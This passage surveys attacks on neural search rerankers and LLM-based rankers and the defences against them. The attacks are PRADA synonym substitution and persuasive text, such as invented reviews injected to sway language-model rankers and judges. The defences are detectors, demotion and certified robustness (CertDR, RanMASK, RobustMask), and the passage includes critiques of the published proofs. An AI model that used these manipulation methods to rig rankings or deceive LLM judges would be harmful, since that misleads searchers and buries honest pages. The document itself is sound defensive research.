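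Perplexity detection is right only 76% of the time on PRADA, even though the attack more than doubles a passage's perplexity, because the detector has no access to the original and ordinary web text varies a great deal. Lists of names, product codes and badly written pages all have high perplexity. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 44 using all three attacks. At that threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 27% of the original passages in the PRADA test and missed 24% of the altered ones.

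RoBERTa's 99.8% accuracy is too high for bad grammar alone to explain. The classifier may have learned patterns specific to PRADA, such as the synonyms it tends to choose. Those patterns would be enough to detect PRADA but wouldn't help against a different attack, and accuracy does fall sharply on attack types missing from the training data. A single RoBERTa classifier trained on all three attacks was 98.0% accurate without the query and 99.4% accurate with it.

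### Filtering a whole list

The benchmark's second test accounts for two features of search results: manipulated documents are far rarer than honest ones, and some honest documents matter more than others. For each test query, the detector checks the top 1,000 BM25 candidates, at most three of which are manipulated, one by each attack. It removes the documents it flags, and the reranker orders the rest. The classifiers had been trained on all three attacks.

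| Filter | Threshold | MRR@10 | Honest documents removed | Relevant documents removed per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before the attack | – | 0.3919 | – | – |
| None, after the attack | – | 0.3599 | – | – |
| Keyword spam score | 0.16 | 0.1215 | 30.3% | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 44.0 | 0.2734 | 26.2% | 0.31 |
| Acceptability | 0.67 | 0.3040 | 26.4% | 0.26 |
| BERT, document only | 0.99 | 0.3856 | 2.2% | 0.02 |
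| RoBERTa, document only | 0.99 | 0.3852 | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa, with query | 0.50 | 0.3447 | 0.8% | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa, with query | 0.99 | 0.3561 | 0.5% | 0.10 |

The attack lowers MRR@10 by 0.0320, and the RoBERTa classifier without the query recovers 0.0253 of that, or 79%. This is a good result for a defence that does not change the reranker, and the BERT version does equally well. At a threshold of 0.99, the classifier removes a document only if it is at least 99% confident that it is manipulated. At the default threshold of 0.50, RoBERTa without the query still reaches an MRR@10 of 0.3836.

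The three simpler detectors do far more harm than the attack. They remove more than a quarter of all unmanipulated documents, and the keyword score removes most of the relevant ones. When Chen and colleagues tuned the detectors' thresholds for the best MRR@10, the detectors removed almost nothing, which left the ranking as it was after the attack. Perplexity and acceptability give some evidence of a PRADA attack, but not enough to justify removing documents.

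Surprisingly, the classifier that also receives the query lowers MRR@10 to 0.3447 at the default threshold, which is worse than having no defence. It was the most accurate detector in the single-document test, and here it wrongly removes a smaller share of honest documents than the version without the query. MRR@10 falls because the classifier disproportionately removes relevant documents. It discards 0.13 of them per query, and most queries have only one, so its false-alarm rate is about 13% on relevant documents, compared with 0.8% on honest documents in general.

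Chen and colleagues attribute this to what the classifier learns. An attack makes a document look relevant to a particular query, whereas most of the originals in the training data matched their queries poorly because they came from rank 51 or below. A classifier that receives both the query and the document therefore partly learns to detect relevance and flag relevant documents as manipulated. Adding relevant passages to the unmanipulated half of the training data might correct this, but Chen and colleagues did not test it. Leaving out the query is simpler and also lets the detector run at indexing time.

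MRR@10 slightly overstates how well the successful filters work, because it also rises when a filter wrongly removes an unmanipulated document ranked above the relevant one. At the 0.99 threshold, RoBERTa without the query removes an average of 0.57 documents ranked above the relevant one, of which 0.40 are manipulated and 0.17 are not.

### How many honest pages go with them

Because almost all documents are unmanipulated, even a 1.2% false-alarm rate can make most removals wrong. If 3 of 1,000 candidates are manipulated, RoBERTa at the 0.99 threshold catches 96.8% of them, or nearly all three. It also removes 1.2% of the other 997, or about 12 unmanipulated documents, so only about one removal in five is correct.

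In general, if a share π of the documents is manipulated, the detector catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of its flags that are correct is

π·t / ( π·t + (1 − π)·f ).

When honest and manipulated documents are equally common, as in the single-document test, almost 99% of the same detector's removals are correct. That share falls to 20% when 3 in 1,000 documents are manipulated, and to below 1% when 1 in 10,000 are. For half the removals to be correct at 3 in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3%.

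These mistakes barely affect MRR@10 because most of the 12 wrongly removed documents are far down a list of 1,000, where nobody would have seen them. Only about one query in 50 loses a relevant document. The mistakes matter more if the detector runs at indexing, because a page it removes then disappears from every search, including those it answers best. If the 1.2% rate held across the whole MS MARCO collection, the detector would delete about 106,000 passages. A real search engine that used such a detector would need a way for site owners to find out about removals and challenge them.

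### Lowering the score instead of removing the page

A gentler option is to keep suspect documents and subtract a penalty from their scores. If p(d) is the detector's estimate of the probability that document d is manipulated, the new score could be

f′(q, d) = f(q, d) − λ·p(d),

where λ is the largest possible penalty. Take the rice example after the attack, when A scores 0.92, B 0.64 and C 0.67. Suppose the detector gives C a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, but mistakenly gives A 0.6. Removing everything above 0.5 would delete both C and A, and the user would lose the best answer. With λ = 0.2, the scores become 0.80 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.49 for C. The correct order returns despite the mistake about A.

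A strong enough attack can still overcome a limited penalty. If the attack had raised C to 0.85, the penalty would have left it at 0.67, still ahead of B. Raising λ strengthens the penalty but brings it closer to removal. The benchmark tests only removal, so its results don't show which λ strikes the best balance.

Recent work has tried other forms of demotion, mostly for search engines in which a large language model writes an answer from the retrieved pages. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied pages rewritten to attract citations from such a model. They added a small trainable component to an existing reranker and, using only 36 training cases, trained it to place each manipulated page below its original and below another honest page. The loss also discouraged changes to the relative order of the two honest pages. When GPT-5.5 wrote answers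 from the top five of ten candidates, this reranker reduced the share of answers that used the manipulated page from 45.5% to 10.1%. The answers also used more of the honest pages than they did without a defence. However, the method changes the ranker's scores and, unlike detection, produces no separate verdict that a site owner could dispute.

### Detectors for newer rankers

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent equivalent of the 2023 detectors, built for rankings produced by language models. The attacks it considers add persuasive text to a product listing or web page, such as an invented customer review that praises the product and criticises named rivals. The main detector is a language model that rates each text for five persuasive techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparisons with competitors, and a story that leads to a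 recommendation. In practice, one strong technique is enough for the system to flag a text.

The system caught 89.6% of attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It moves flagged items to the bottom of the list, which according to Yu and colleagues blocks the same attacks as removing them would. A shopper can still find a wrongly demoted item in a list of ten products, but moving an item to the bottom of 1,000 search results has the same effect as removing it.

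Yu and colleagues also measured the harm to honest sellers. On a subset of 120 queries, their system pushed 0.6% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 4.0% for paraphrasing every listing before ranking and 4.5% for cutting every listing to 500 characters. They acknowledge that a 1.2% false-alarm rate would still produce many false flags in a large catalogue, so the system records a reason for each flag that a seller can contest.

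These results call for caution because the same language model wrote the attacks, ranked the items and judged the texts, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise, although a second model from the same family gave similar results on a sample. A simple check on text length caught 87.2% of one kind of attack and 80.2% of the other, because the attacks were much longer than ordinary listings. On web pages, the detection rates fell to 50% and 77%. The paper lists TopCited.ai, which already uses the system, as an affiliation. The judge also needs one language-model call for each candidate and receives the names of the competing items, so its verdicts depend on the list and can't simply be stored at indexing. *GEO-Bench* (2026) points out that injected text can also deceive language-model judges.

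Perplexity, which exposed PRADA, has almost no value against these newer attacks. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a perplexity filter caught only 3% to 5% of the persuasive texts. In tests by Li and colleagues, manipulated pages influenced 50.0% of answers with such a filter and 50.3% without one. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also found perplexity ineffective over a whole text, and instead compared the perplexity of two parts of the same text. This can expose an inserted passage that differs from its surroundings, but synonym swaps scattered through a document might raise the perplexity of both parts and leave little difference between them.

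None of these newer defences has a published result against PRADA, and no one seems to have re-run the 2023 benchmark with current models. The evidence on detecting synonym substitution still comes from the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from 2023.

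## Proving that no synonym substitution can reach the top K

Engineers can test a trained reranker or a detector only by attacking it, and a defence that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next one. The retriever that Tamber and colleagues trained, for example, resisted a short search but not a longer one. In certification, the defender instead specifies a set of permitted changes, such as every replacement of words by listed synonyms, and proves that no change in the set can lift a document into the top K results. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, so an attacker who stays within the set gains nothing by searching longer, stealing the model's weights or learning how the defence works.

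Wu and colleagues made the first attempt at such a proof for rerankers in their certification study of 2022, and they call the method CertDR. A reranker has certified top-K robustness on a query if

rank(d′) > K for every document d below rank K and every d′ in B(d, ε).

The guarantee is for ε = 1, which lets the attacker replace every word, whereas PRADA replaced at most 20 or 50. It holds even if the owners of all the pages below rank K attack at the same time, because every altered page still scores below the document at rank K. When K is 10, it does not stop a page from climbing from rank 90 to rank 11, or from rank 10 to rank 1.

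### Averaging over random copies

Nobody can check 10³⁴ versions of a passage one by one, so the proof has to bound them all together. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) did this for small text classifiers by computing, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce when every word was free to vary. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) explains that this method needs whole-word vectors as input, so it does not apply to models like BERT that split words into pieces.

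Ye and colleagues turned instead to randomized smoothing, a technique from image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a classifier that copes well with random noise. The smoothed version adds noise to an image many times, labels each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Two images that differ only slightly produce much the same noisy copies, so the share of copies given each label can't differ by much, whichever network labels them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this gave a certified accuracy of 49% against any change of Euclidean length below 0.5, which is about the length of changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range. No other kind of certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

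A defender can't add a little noise to a word as it can to a pixel, so Ye and colleagues replace words at random. Each word w has a replacement set T(w) of similar words, including w itself. To make a random copy of a text, the defender draws a replacement for each word w from T(w), independently and uniformly. T(w) differs from the synonym set S(w), which lists the replacements the attacker can use.

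On film reviews, ordinary BERT was right about 91% of the time without an attack and 20.1% of the time under one. The smoothed BERT had a certified accuracy of 87.35%, so for that share of the reviews no combination of listed synonyms could change the model's correct prediction. This guarantee is much stronger than surviving one particular attack. On Amazon product reviews, which have five possible labels, certified accuracy was only 24.92% with a smaller network, though the best earlier method reached just 14.00%.

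For ranking, Wu and colleagues average scores instead of counting votes:

f̄(q, d) = the average of f(q, R) over random copies R of d.

One copy of the rice tin advertisement might read "Dry rice in our metal tin stays for months". The smoothed ranker scores many such copies and sorts the candidates by their average scores. Wu and colleagues also train the underlying reranker on randomly altered documents, because a model trained only on ordinary text ranks these copies badly. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying large language models, still uses smoothing over similar words. It masks random words and replaces them with similar ones.

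### How much an attack can add

The proof depends on how many random copies an altered document shares with its original. Suppose the attacker replaces "keeps" with "lasts", and each word has a replacement set of ten words, nine of which appear in both sets. Then the original could also have produced 90% of the copies that the altered document can produce.

For each word, let o_w be the smallest such overlap with any of its synonyms:

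o_w = min over w′ in S(w) of |T(w) ∩ T(w′)| / |T(w)|.

The copies vary each word independently, so the overlaps multiply. However the attacker chooses the synonyms, the altered document shares at least a fraction Π o_w of its copies with the original. The fraction it does not share is at most

o_d = 1 − Π o_w.

The theorem is that no permitted version d′ can gain more than this:

f̄(q, d′) ≤ f̄(q, d) + o_d.

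If three words have an overlap of 0.9 and all the others have an overlap of 1, then o_d = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If twenty words have an overlap of 0.9, o_d is 0.878, and the theorem says very little, since scores only run from 0 to 1. (When the attacker may change only some of the words, the product takes in only that many of the smallest overlaps.)

Wu and colleagues prove the theorem by treating the ranker as unknown and solving for the worst possible one. A shorter argument gives the same bound. Assume, as they do, that a word and its synonyms have replacement sets of the same size. Then d and d′ have the same number N of copies, all equally likely, and subtracting one average from the other cancels the copies they share:

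f̄(q, d′) − f̄(q, d) = (1/N) · [ Σ f over copies that only d′ has − Σ f over copies that only d has ].

Every score is between 0 and 1, so the second sum is at least 0 and the first sum is at most the number of copies that only d′ has, which is at most o_d · N. Dividing by N gives the theorem.

Nothing in this argument depends on how the ranker works, so the same certificate applies to BERT, to BM25 with its scores rescaled, or to a model that does not exist yet. That generality has a price. The bound has to allow for the worst ranker imaginable, and Wu and colleagues prove that such a ranker exists. Let p be the average score of d. Build a ranker that gives 1 to every copy that only d′ has, 0 to every copy that only d has, and 1 to just enough of the shared copies to make the average for d equal p. The attack then raises the score by exactly o_d. If there are too few shared copies to reach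 p, the ranker gives 1 to every copy of d′, and the altered document reaches the maximum score. (The published proof seems to pair these two constructions with the wrong cases, but the result stands.)

No one can improve the bound knowing only a document's average score. In practice, the bound must be very pessimistic, because the worst-case ranker would give the maximum score to a text containing one particular synonym and zero to the same text with another. A reranker trained on randomly altered documents is unlikely to behave like that. If the proof fails for a query, a successful attack may still not exist.

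### From one document to the whole list

Write s(K) for the averaged score of the document at rank K. A document below rank K stays out of the top K if even its highest possible score, f̄(q, d) + o_d, is less than s(K). None of these documents has a higher averaged score than the one at rank K + 1, so the whole list is safe if

s(K) − s(K + 1) > the largest o_d among the documents below rank K.

Suppose the averaged scores of the three rice documents are the same as their original scores, 0.92 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.58 for C. Suppose also that B and C each contain three words with an overlap of 0.9. For K = 1, the gap between A and B is 0.28. Synonym substitutions can raise B's averaged score by at most 0.271, to 0.911, so A keeps first place against every permitted attack.

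The test is stricter than it needs to be, because it combines the score of the best document below the line with the o_d of the most changeable one. If C had an o_d of 0.30, the test would fail because 0.28 is less than 0.30, even though C could reach at most 0.88, which is still below A. Checking each document against its own limit would certify this query and others like it. The per-document inequality is a step in Wu and colleagues' derivation, but they simplify it before using it.

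A further difficulty is that nobody can average over all the copies. Wu and colleagues estimate each score from 1,000 random copies and accept a 5% chance of certifying a query wrongly. They take the allowance for sampling error from Ye and colleagues, whose formula is

error = 2 · √( (ln(1/α) + ln m) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of copies, α is the accepted chance of a mistake and m is the number of averages to estimate. With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and m = 2, for the scores at ranks K and K + 1, the error is 0.086. The gap must exceed the largest o_d by at least this much. In the rice example, the gap of 0.28 would have to be more than 0.357, so the certificate for K = 1 is lost. For K = 2, the gap between B and C is only 0.06, and no certificate is possible even if synonyms have no effect at all.

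This allowance is large compared with the score gaps between neighbouring documents in a ranked list. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so in a list of 100 documents the 99 gaps add up to at most 1, and no more than 11 of them can exceed 0.086. Even a perfectly robust ranker could therefore be certified for at most 11 values of K on any one query. Using more copies reduces the allowance slowly. Reducing it to 0.0086 would take 100,000 copies of each document, each requiring a full pass through the network.

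The formula may also understate the error in this setting. It covers only the two scores on either side of the top-K cutoff, but the same kind of sampling also determines which documents are at those ranks. Covering all 100 averages (m = 100) would raise the error to 0.123. A 5% chance of a mistake per query also matters when few queries pass. If none of 200 test queries were truly robust, the procedure could in the worst case certify ten of them, though the real number of mistakes is probably much smaller because the formula is conservative.

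### Why long pages are hard to certify

Every word with an overlap below 1 increases o_d, so queries with long texts are harder to certify. Suppose one word in twenty has an overlap of 0.9. A 58-word passage then has about three such words and an o_d of 0.271. The first 400 words of a web page, about as much as fits in BERT's input, have twenty and an o_d of 0.878. An average MS MARCO document of 1,129 words has 56 and an o_d of 0.997. One such long page anywhere below rank K is enough to block the certificate for the whole query.

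A long page can pass only if nearly all its words have an overlap of exactly 1. This is possible because of how Ye and colleagues build the replacement sets. They call two words synonyms if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.8, then link synonyms into chains, so that a word is grouped with its synonyms, their synonyms, and so on. T(w) contains the 100 words most similar to w in its group, or the whole group if it has fewer than 100. All words in a small group therefore have the same replacement set and an overlap of 1, so only words in large groups can have a lower overlap.

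Neither Ye and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report what share of words has an overlap of 1, and Wu and colleagues do not give the size of their replacement sets either. The results for film reviews suggest that the share is very high. In classification, an attack can lower the correct label's share of the votes and also raise another label's, so a review is certified only if the difference between the two shares exceeds 2 · o_d. That difference is at most 1, so o_d must be below 0.5 for every certified review. A certified review can therefore contain at most six words with an overlap of 0.9, and reviews often run to a few hundred words. Since 87% of the reviews were certified, almost all the words in those reviews must have had an overlap of 1.

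Ye and colleagues also varied the maximum size of the replacement sets, using a small network on the same reviews.

| Maximum set size | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Larger sets bring more groups under the limit, so more overlaps equal 1 and the difference between the two columns shrinks from 23 percentage points to 2, but ordinary accuracy eventually collapses. With an overlap of 1, the random copies are the same whichever word of the group the author wrote, so the smoothed model cannot distinguish "keeps" from "lasts", or from any other word linked to them by a chain of synonyms. The certificate comes from discarding that information, which also helps explain why the smoothed reranker orders clean lists less well than ordinary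 BERT.

### How many queries pass

Wu and colleagues tested 200 queries from each MS MARCO collection, with 100 candidates per query. The table gives the certified robust query rate, the share of queries for which the proof succeeded.

| K | BERT, documents | BERT, passages | BM25, documents | BM25, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 15.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
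| 4 | 10.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 15.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

BERT's first result is provably safe for 31 of the 200 document queries and 28 of the 200 passage queries. For the first page of results (K = 10), the guarantee covers only 6 document queries and 19 passage queries. These numbers are modest, especially compared with the 87% for film reviews, but the proof allows the attacker to change every word.

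Much of the difference comes from the task. A classifier can give nearly all the votes on a film review to one label, making the gap close to 1. A reranker scores 100 documents over the same range, and neighbouring documents often have similar scores. A highly relevant page may score far above the rest, which would explain why BERT does best for small K. Lower in the ranking, the gaps are probably too small to exceed the sampling error, regardless of how synonyms affect the scores.

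The rates do not fall steadily. On passages, BERT's rate rises from 7.5% at K = 4 to 15.0% at K = 5. Wu and colleagues found that the fifth document could easily move into the top four, but documents ranked below fifth could not easily enter the top five. Each certificate depends on the gap at one rank, so a search engine could set K for each query where the gap is widest.

At K = 1, the rates for documents and passages are almost equal, even though the average document is about twenty times as long as the average passage. This would be hard to explain if overlaps below 1 were common, so it agrees with the evidence from the film reviews.

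Duet, a neural ranker that predates BERT, reached 9.5% on documents and 7.0% on passages at K = 1, but 0% on both at K = 10. BM25 stayed at 0.5% on documents from K = 30 to K = 90, where BERT was at 0%. That 0.5% is one query out of 200, which is too little evidence to infer, as Wu and colleagues do, that word statistics are more robust than word vectors.

### Does CertDR stop more attacks?

Certified rates don't measure how well the smoothed ranker withstands an actual attack, so Wu and colleagues also tested it against PRADA. They report attack success rates of 40.0% on documents and 57.4% on passages, compared with 57.0% and 64.6% for random synonym augmentation. At first sight, certification provides both a proof and the better practical defence.

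However, the figures for augmentation cover all 200 queries, while those for CertDR cover only the queries it certified. For CertDR, Wu and colleagues use a conditional success rate, which is the average share of attacked documents that rise across the certified queries. They adapted it from a measure for text classifiers in Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*. They set K to 10 for documents and 5 for passages, and CertDR certified 3.0% and 15.0% of queries at those settings. The 40.0% therefore comes from about 6 queries and the 57.4% from about 30.

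These queries are atypical, because a query can be certified only if its scores have a wide gap and every document below the gap has a small o_d. A small o_d means that synonyms can barely change the averaged score, so an attack is likely to fail whether or not anyone has computed a certificate. Augmentation might also have done better on those 6 queries than its average of 57.0%, but Wu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

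Because of the missing queries, CertDR could be either worse than augmentation or much better. If the success rate is 40.0% on 3% of the document queries and unknown on the other 97%, the rate over all of them could be anything from about 1% to 98%. For passages, the range is 9% to 94%.

The conditional success rate also counts rises in rank that the certificate doesn't rule out. For a classifier, an attack succeeds if the label changes, which is what the certificate guarantees won't happen. In ranking, any rise counts as a success, but the certificate only guarantees that documents stay out of the top K, so 40% of the attacked documents can rise in lists with a valid certificate. A more useful test would count how often attacked documents enter the top K, over all 200 queries, for both defences.

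Even if CertDR reduces attacks, smoothing may not be the only reason. CertDR's underlying reranker is trained on documents with random replacements, which is a form of synonym augmentation. Testing the reranker with and without the averaging step would separate the effect of smoothing from that of augmentation.

*RobustMask* (Liu et al., December 2025) gives 57.4% as PRADA's success rate against CertDR and uses it as the baseline for its own defence, without mentioning that the figure covers only certified queries. It also quotes CertDR's certified rate of 9.5% alongside the 57.4%, although the certified rate is for K = 10 and the success rate is for K = 5.

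### When the list may already contain manipulated pages

Wu and colleagues compute their certificates on clean lists. The theorem starts from an original document d and bounds the score of every altered version. But a search engine has only the pages that are on the web today, and some of those may already be altered.

The engine can still run the procedure on the list it sees, but the certificate then guarantees only that no further substitution will move a page into the current top K. Some pages already there may have been promoted by earlier substitutions.

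Suppose an attack has raised the averaged score of C, the rice tin advertisement, to 0.85, while B, the honest advice, still has 0.64. C now ranks second, 0.21 above B. If only one word in B has an overlap below 1, and that overlap is 0.9, B has an o_d of 0.1. With the sampling error, the gap needs to exceed 0.186, so the engine can issue a certificate for K = 2. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees that no synonym substitution can move B back into second place, ahead of the advertisement.

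Research on images has deliberately used certificates around manipulated inputs. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the size of the region around the manipulated image in which every image is certified to get the same wrong label.

The symmetry of the synonym sets offers a way back to the original list. Wu and colleagues, following Ye and colleagues, assume that if "lasts" is a synonym of "keeps", then "keeps" is a synonym of "lasts". In that case, an attacker who turned d into d′ could also have turned d′ into d, so the unknown original is one of the permitted versions of the page that the engine has. The theorem of Ye and colleagues limits changes in both directions, which gives

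f̄(q, d) ≥ f̄(q, d′) − o_d′.

The engine can compute everything on the right-hand side from the visible page, so it can work out the lowest score the original could have had.

This leads to a second kind of certificate, which Wu and colleagues do not compute, showing that manipulation has not changed which pages are in the top K. Assume that attackers edit only their own pages and that the edits never lower a page's score. Then any page now below rank K originally scored no higher than it does now. If every page in the visible top K has an averaged score that exceeds s(K + 1) by more than its own o_d, the same pages would have been in the top K without any manipulation. In the example, C fails this test. If it has three words with an overlap of 0.9, its original could have scored as low as 0.579, below B's 0.64.

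Failing the test is not evidence of manipulation. An honest page with the same score and the same overlaps would also fail, so the engine has no grounds for removing C. A failure means only that the engine can't certify second place. Few queries are likely to pass the test, because it needs the same kind of wide gap as the original certificate.

The symmetry depends on how the attacker finds synonyms. A similarity threshold such as 0.8 is symmetric because similarity is the same in both directions. A rule that allows the ten nearest words is not symmetric, since a rare word may have a common word among its ten nearest neighbours without being among that word's ten. If the attacker used such a rule, the original page could lie outside the set that the engine checks. The same problem arises, in both directions, if the attacker uses even one synonym missing from the defender's list.

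## Certificates from random masking, without a known synonym list

The certificate of Wu and colleagues assumes that an attacker keeps to a known synonym list, but nobody can enforce this. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, raised this objection to the certified defences for text classifiers. No list drawn up in advance could cover all the substitutions used in published attacks. One attack picks from up to 50 synonyms per word, another uses BERT to generate replacements during the attack, and a third misspells words.

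Zeng and colleagues hide random words instead of replacing them. If a mask covers every word the attacker changed, the attacker's choice of replacements has no effect. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues applied this idea to rerankers in *RobustMask*. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who developed perturbation-invariant training.) RobustMask makes many copies of a document, hides a fixed share of the words in each copy at random, and ranks the document by its average score over the copies. Liu and colleagues claim a proof that holds for any replacement words, including misspellings, even if the attacker changes up to 30% of a document. The idea is sound, but the printed theorem is wrong, and a corrected version proves much less.

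### The chance of hiding every changed word

Suppose the ten-word rice tin advertisement reads "Dry rice in our steel canister keeps for many months". For each copy, the defender keeps three words at random and replaces the other seven with a mask token, a placeholder that BERT learned to treat as a missing word during its original training. One copy might show only "rice", "our" and "months".

The attacker now changes "canister" to "fridge" and "keeps" to "lasts". "Fridge" is not a synonym of "canister", so a synonym certificate would not apply. But the copy that shows only "rice", "our" and "months" is the same as before the attack.

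There are 120 ways to choose three words out of ten, and 56 ways to choose them from the eight that the attacker left alone. So 56 copies stay the same and 64 can change, a share of 64/120 = 0.533. For a document of T words, of which the defender keeps k visible and the attacker changes R, the share of copies that can change is

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In a long document, Δ is close to 1 − ρᴿ, where ρ is the share of words masked. Each changed word has a chance ρ of being hidden, and a copy stays the same only if the mask hides all of them.

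Write g(q, d) for the average score of document d. As in the synonym proof, the copies that stay the same cancel, which leaves

g(q, d′) − g(q, d) = Δ · (β − β₀).

Here β is the average score of the copies of the attacked document that show at least one changed word, and β₀ is the average for the original document with the same positions visible. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the attack can raise the document's average score by at most βΔ, which is at most Δ. In the example, changing two words can raise the advertisement's average score by at most 0.533. As with synonyms, the worst possible ranker would reach the limit.

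### From pixels to words

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved the limit Δ for image classifiers against an attacker who can set a few pixels to any value. In one test on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they showed the classifier 45 random pixels of an image at a time and took the most common label over many random selections. This method was about 97% accurate, and for more than half of the images they proved that no change to eight pixels would alter a correct label.

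The proof works by counting votes. If the correct label gets a share p of the votes, an attack can take away at most Δ, so the label keeps its majority as long as

p − Δ > 0.5.

For eight changed pixels, Δ is 0.38, so the correct label needs more than 88% of the votes. Levine and Feizi use a cautious lower bound on p, calculated from a sample of copies.

Zeng and colleagues adapted the method to text and called it RanMASK. They report that on AG News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic, more than half of the texts were provably safe against any change of five words. This required masking 90% of the words, and the classifier was still 91.1% accurate. On SST2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, they report that the same guarantee covered changes of only two words. Whether a review is positive often depends on a single word such as "love", and heavy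 masking usually hides it. At 90% masking, accuracy on SST2 dropped to 49.6%.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to tighten the limit from Δ to βΔ, where β is the share of correct votes among the original text's masked copies that show at least one position the attacker will change. The tighter limit is valid because an attack can only remove correct votes that were already there. But the defender doesn't know which positions the attacker will choose, so Zeng and colleagues replace β with p, the overall share of correct votes.

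That shortcut can fail. Suppose each copy of a 20-word review shows seven words, so that Δ is 0.35 for one changed word, and the classifier is right on 80% of the copies, including every copy that shows "love". The shortcut gives 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.52, so the correct label appears to keep its majority. But an attacker who replaces "love" can make the classifier wrong on all the copies that show it, which are 35% of the total, leaving it right on only 45%.

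The reported numbers of certified words also seem to be one too high. With 20% of the words masked, a changed word is visible in about 80% of the copies. Even if every copy voted correctly before the attack, the attacker could affect about 80% of the votes, so this method can't certify even one changed word. Yet Zeng and colleagues report one certified word for SST2 at that masking rate. Their printed procedure raises the number of changed words from zero and returns the first number that fails the test instead of the last that passes, which would explain the discrepancy. *MaskPure* (2024), a related defence that estimates β in the same way, reports one certified word at a masking rate of only 10%. If the reported numbers are one too high, the best results for RanMASK are four words on AG News and one on SST2.

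A proof that covers four or five changed words does not rule out successful attacks that change more. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested RanMASK on AG News against the MAYA attack, which succeeded 78.0% of the time.

### An error in the RobustMask theorem

To certify the top K, Liu and colleagues use the same gap test as the synonym certificate, with a new limit on how much an attack can add. Their Theorem 1 gives this limit as

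g(q, d′) − g(q, d) < α · β · Δ, with α = 1 / C(T, k).

The factor α is the probability of drawing one particular set of visible words. Δ is the total probability of all the sets that include a changed word, so it already equals α times the number of such sets, and multiplying by α again counts α twice. This comes from an independent check of the printed proof, not a published correction, but a two-word document is enough to confirm it.

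Suppose a document has two words, each masked copy shows one of them, and the attacker replaces one word. Then α = 1/2, Δ = 1/2, and β is at most 1, so the theorem limits the gain to 0.25. But a ranker could give a copy a score of 1 if it contains the inserted word and 0 otherwise. The original document's average score would then be 0. After the attack, one of the two copies contains the inserted word, so the average rises to 0.5, and the gain is at least twice the theorem's limit. Without α, the limit is βΔ = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the actual gain.

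The error is far larger for realistic documents. A 58-word passage with 41 words visible has about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible copies, so α is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. With a limit that small, almost any difference between two scores would be enough for a certificate, even against an attacker who changes every word. Such an attacker could paste in a better-ranked passage of the same length and get its score, so the certificate would be false.

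Liu and colleagues report certified rates well below 100%, so their program presumably doesn't use the formula as printed. It is not known what the program uses instead. They posted the paper on 29 December 2025, and no later version, correction or public code seems to have appeared.

Deleting α repairs the formula, but the defender still can't know β. In RanMASK, β comes from the original text because the attack lowers the share of correct votes. A ranking attack raises a score instead, so β is the average score of the attacked text, which the defender has never seen. *RobustMask* estimates β by picking random positions and treating them as changed, but it scores copies of the original document, in which no word has changed. In the two-word example, its estimate of β would be 0, which would imply that no attack could raise the score. Inserting random words before scoring would help a little,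 but an average over random words doesn't predict the effect of the one word an attacker has searched for.

Liu and colleagues defend their estimate with an experiment on 100 examples. When enough words counted as changed, the estimate of β was almost identical to the ordinary average score, so they use one in place of the other. This agreement is expected, because if many positions count as changed, nearly every copy shows at least one of them, and the two averages are taken over nearly the same copies. The agreement doesn't show how high an attack could push the score. Without more knowledge of the ranker, the only safe value is β = 1, which brings the limit back to the Δ of Levine and Feizi.

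The printed procedure also compares plain averages over sampled copies without allowing for sampling error, a smaller gap that is easy to close. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls such an allowance essential for smoothing certificates, because without it they can overstate the protection they give. Levine and Feizi include one, as do Zeng and colleagues.

### What a corrected certificate could cover

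Liu and colleagues claim that their method certifies the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. They also claim that it certifies over 20% of the candidates in the top ten against any change to up to 30% of their content.

The comparison with CertDR is between different guarantees, because CertDR lets the attacker replace every word but only with listed synonyms, while RobustMask allows any replacement but limits the number of words. Liu and colleagues do not state that limit alongside the 58%. Their procedure also uses the same counting loop as RanMASK, so it would count one word as certified for a query as soon as the document at rank K scored higher than the next one, before proving anything about an attack.

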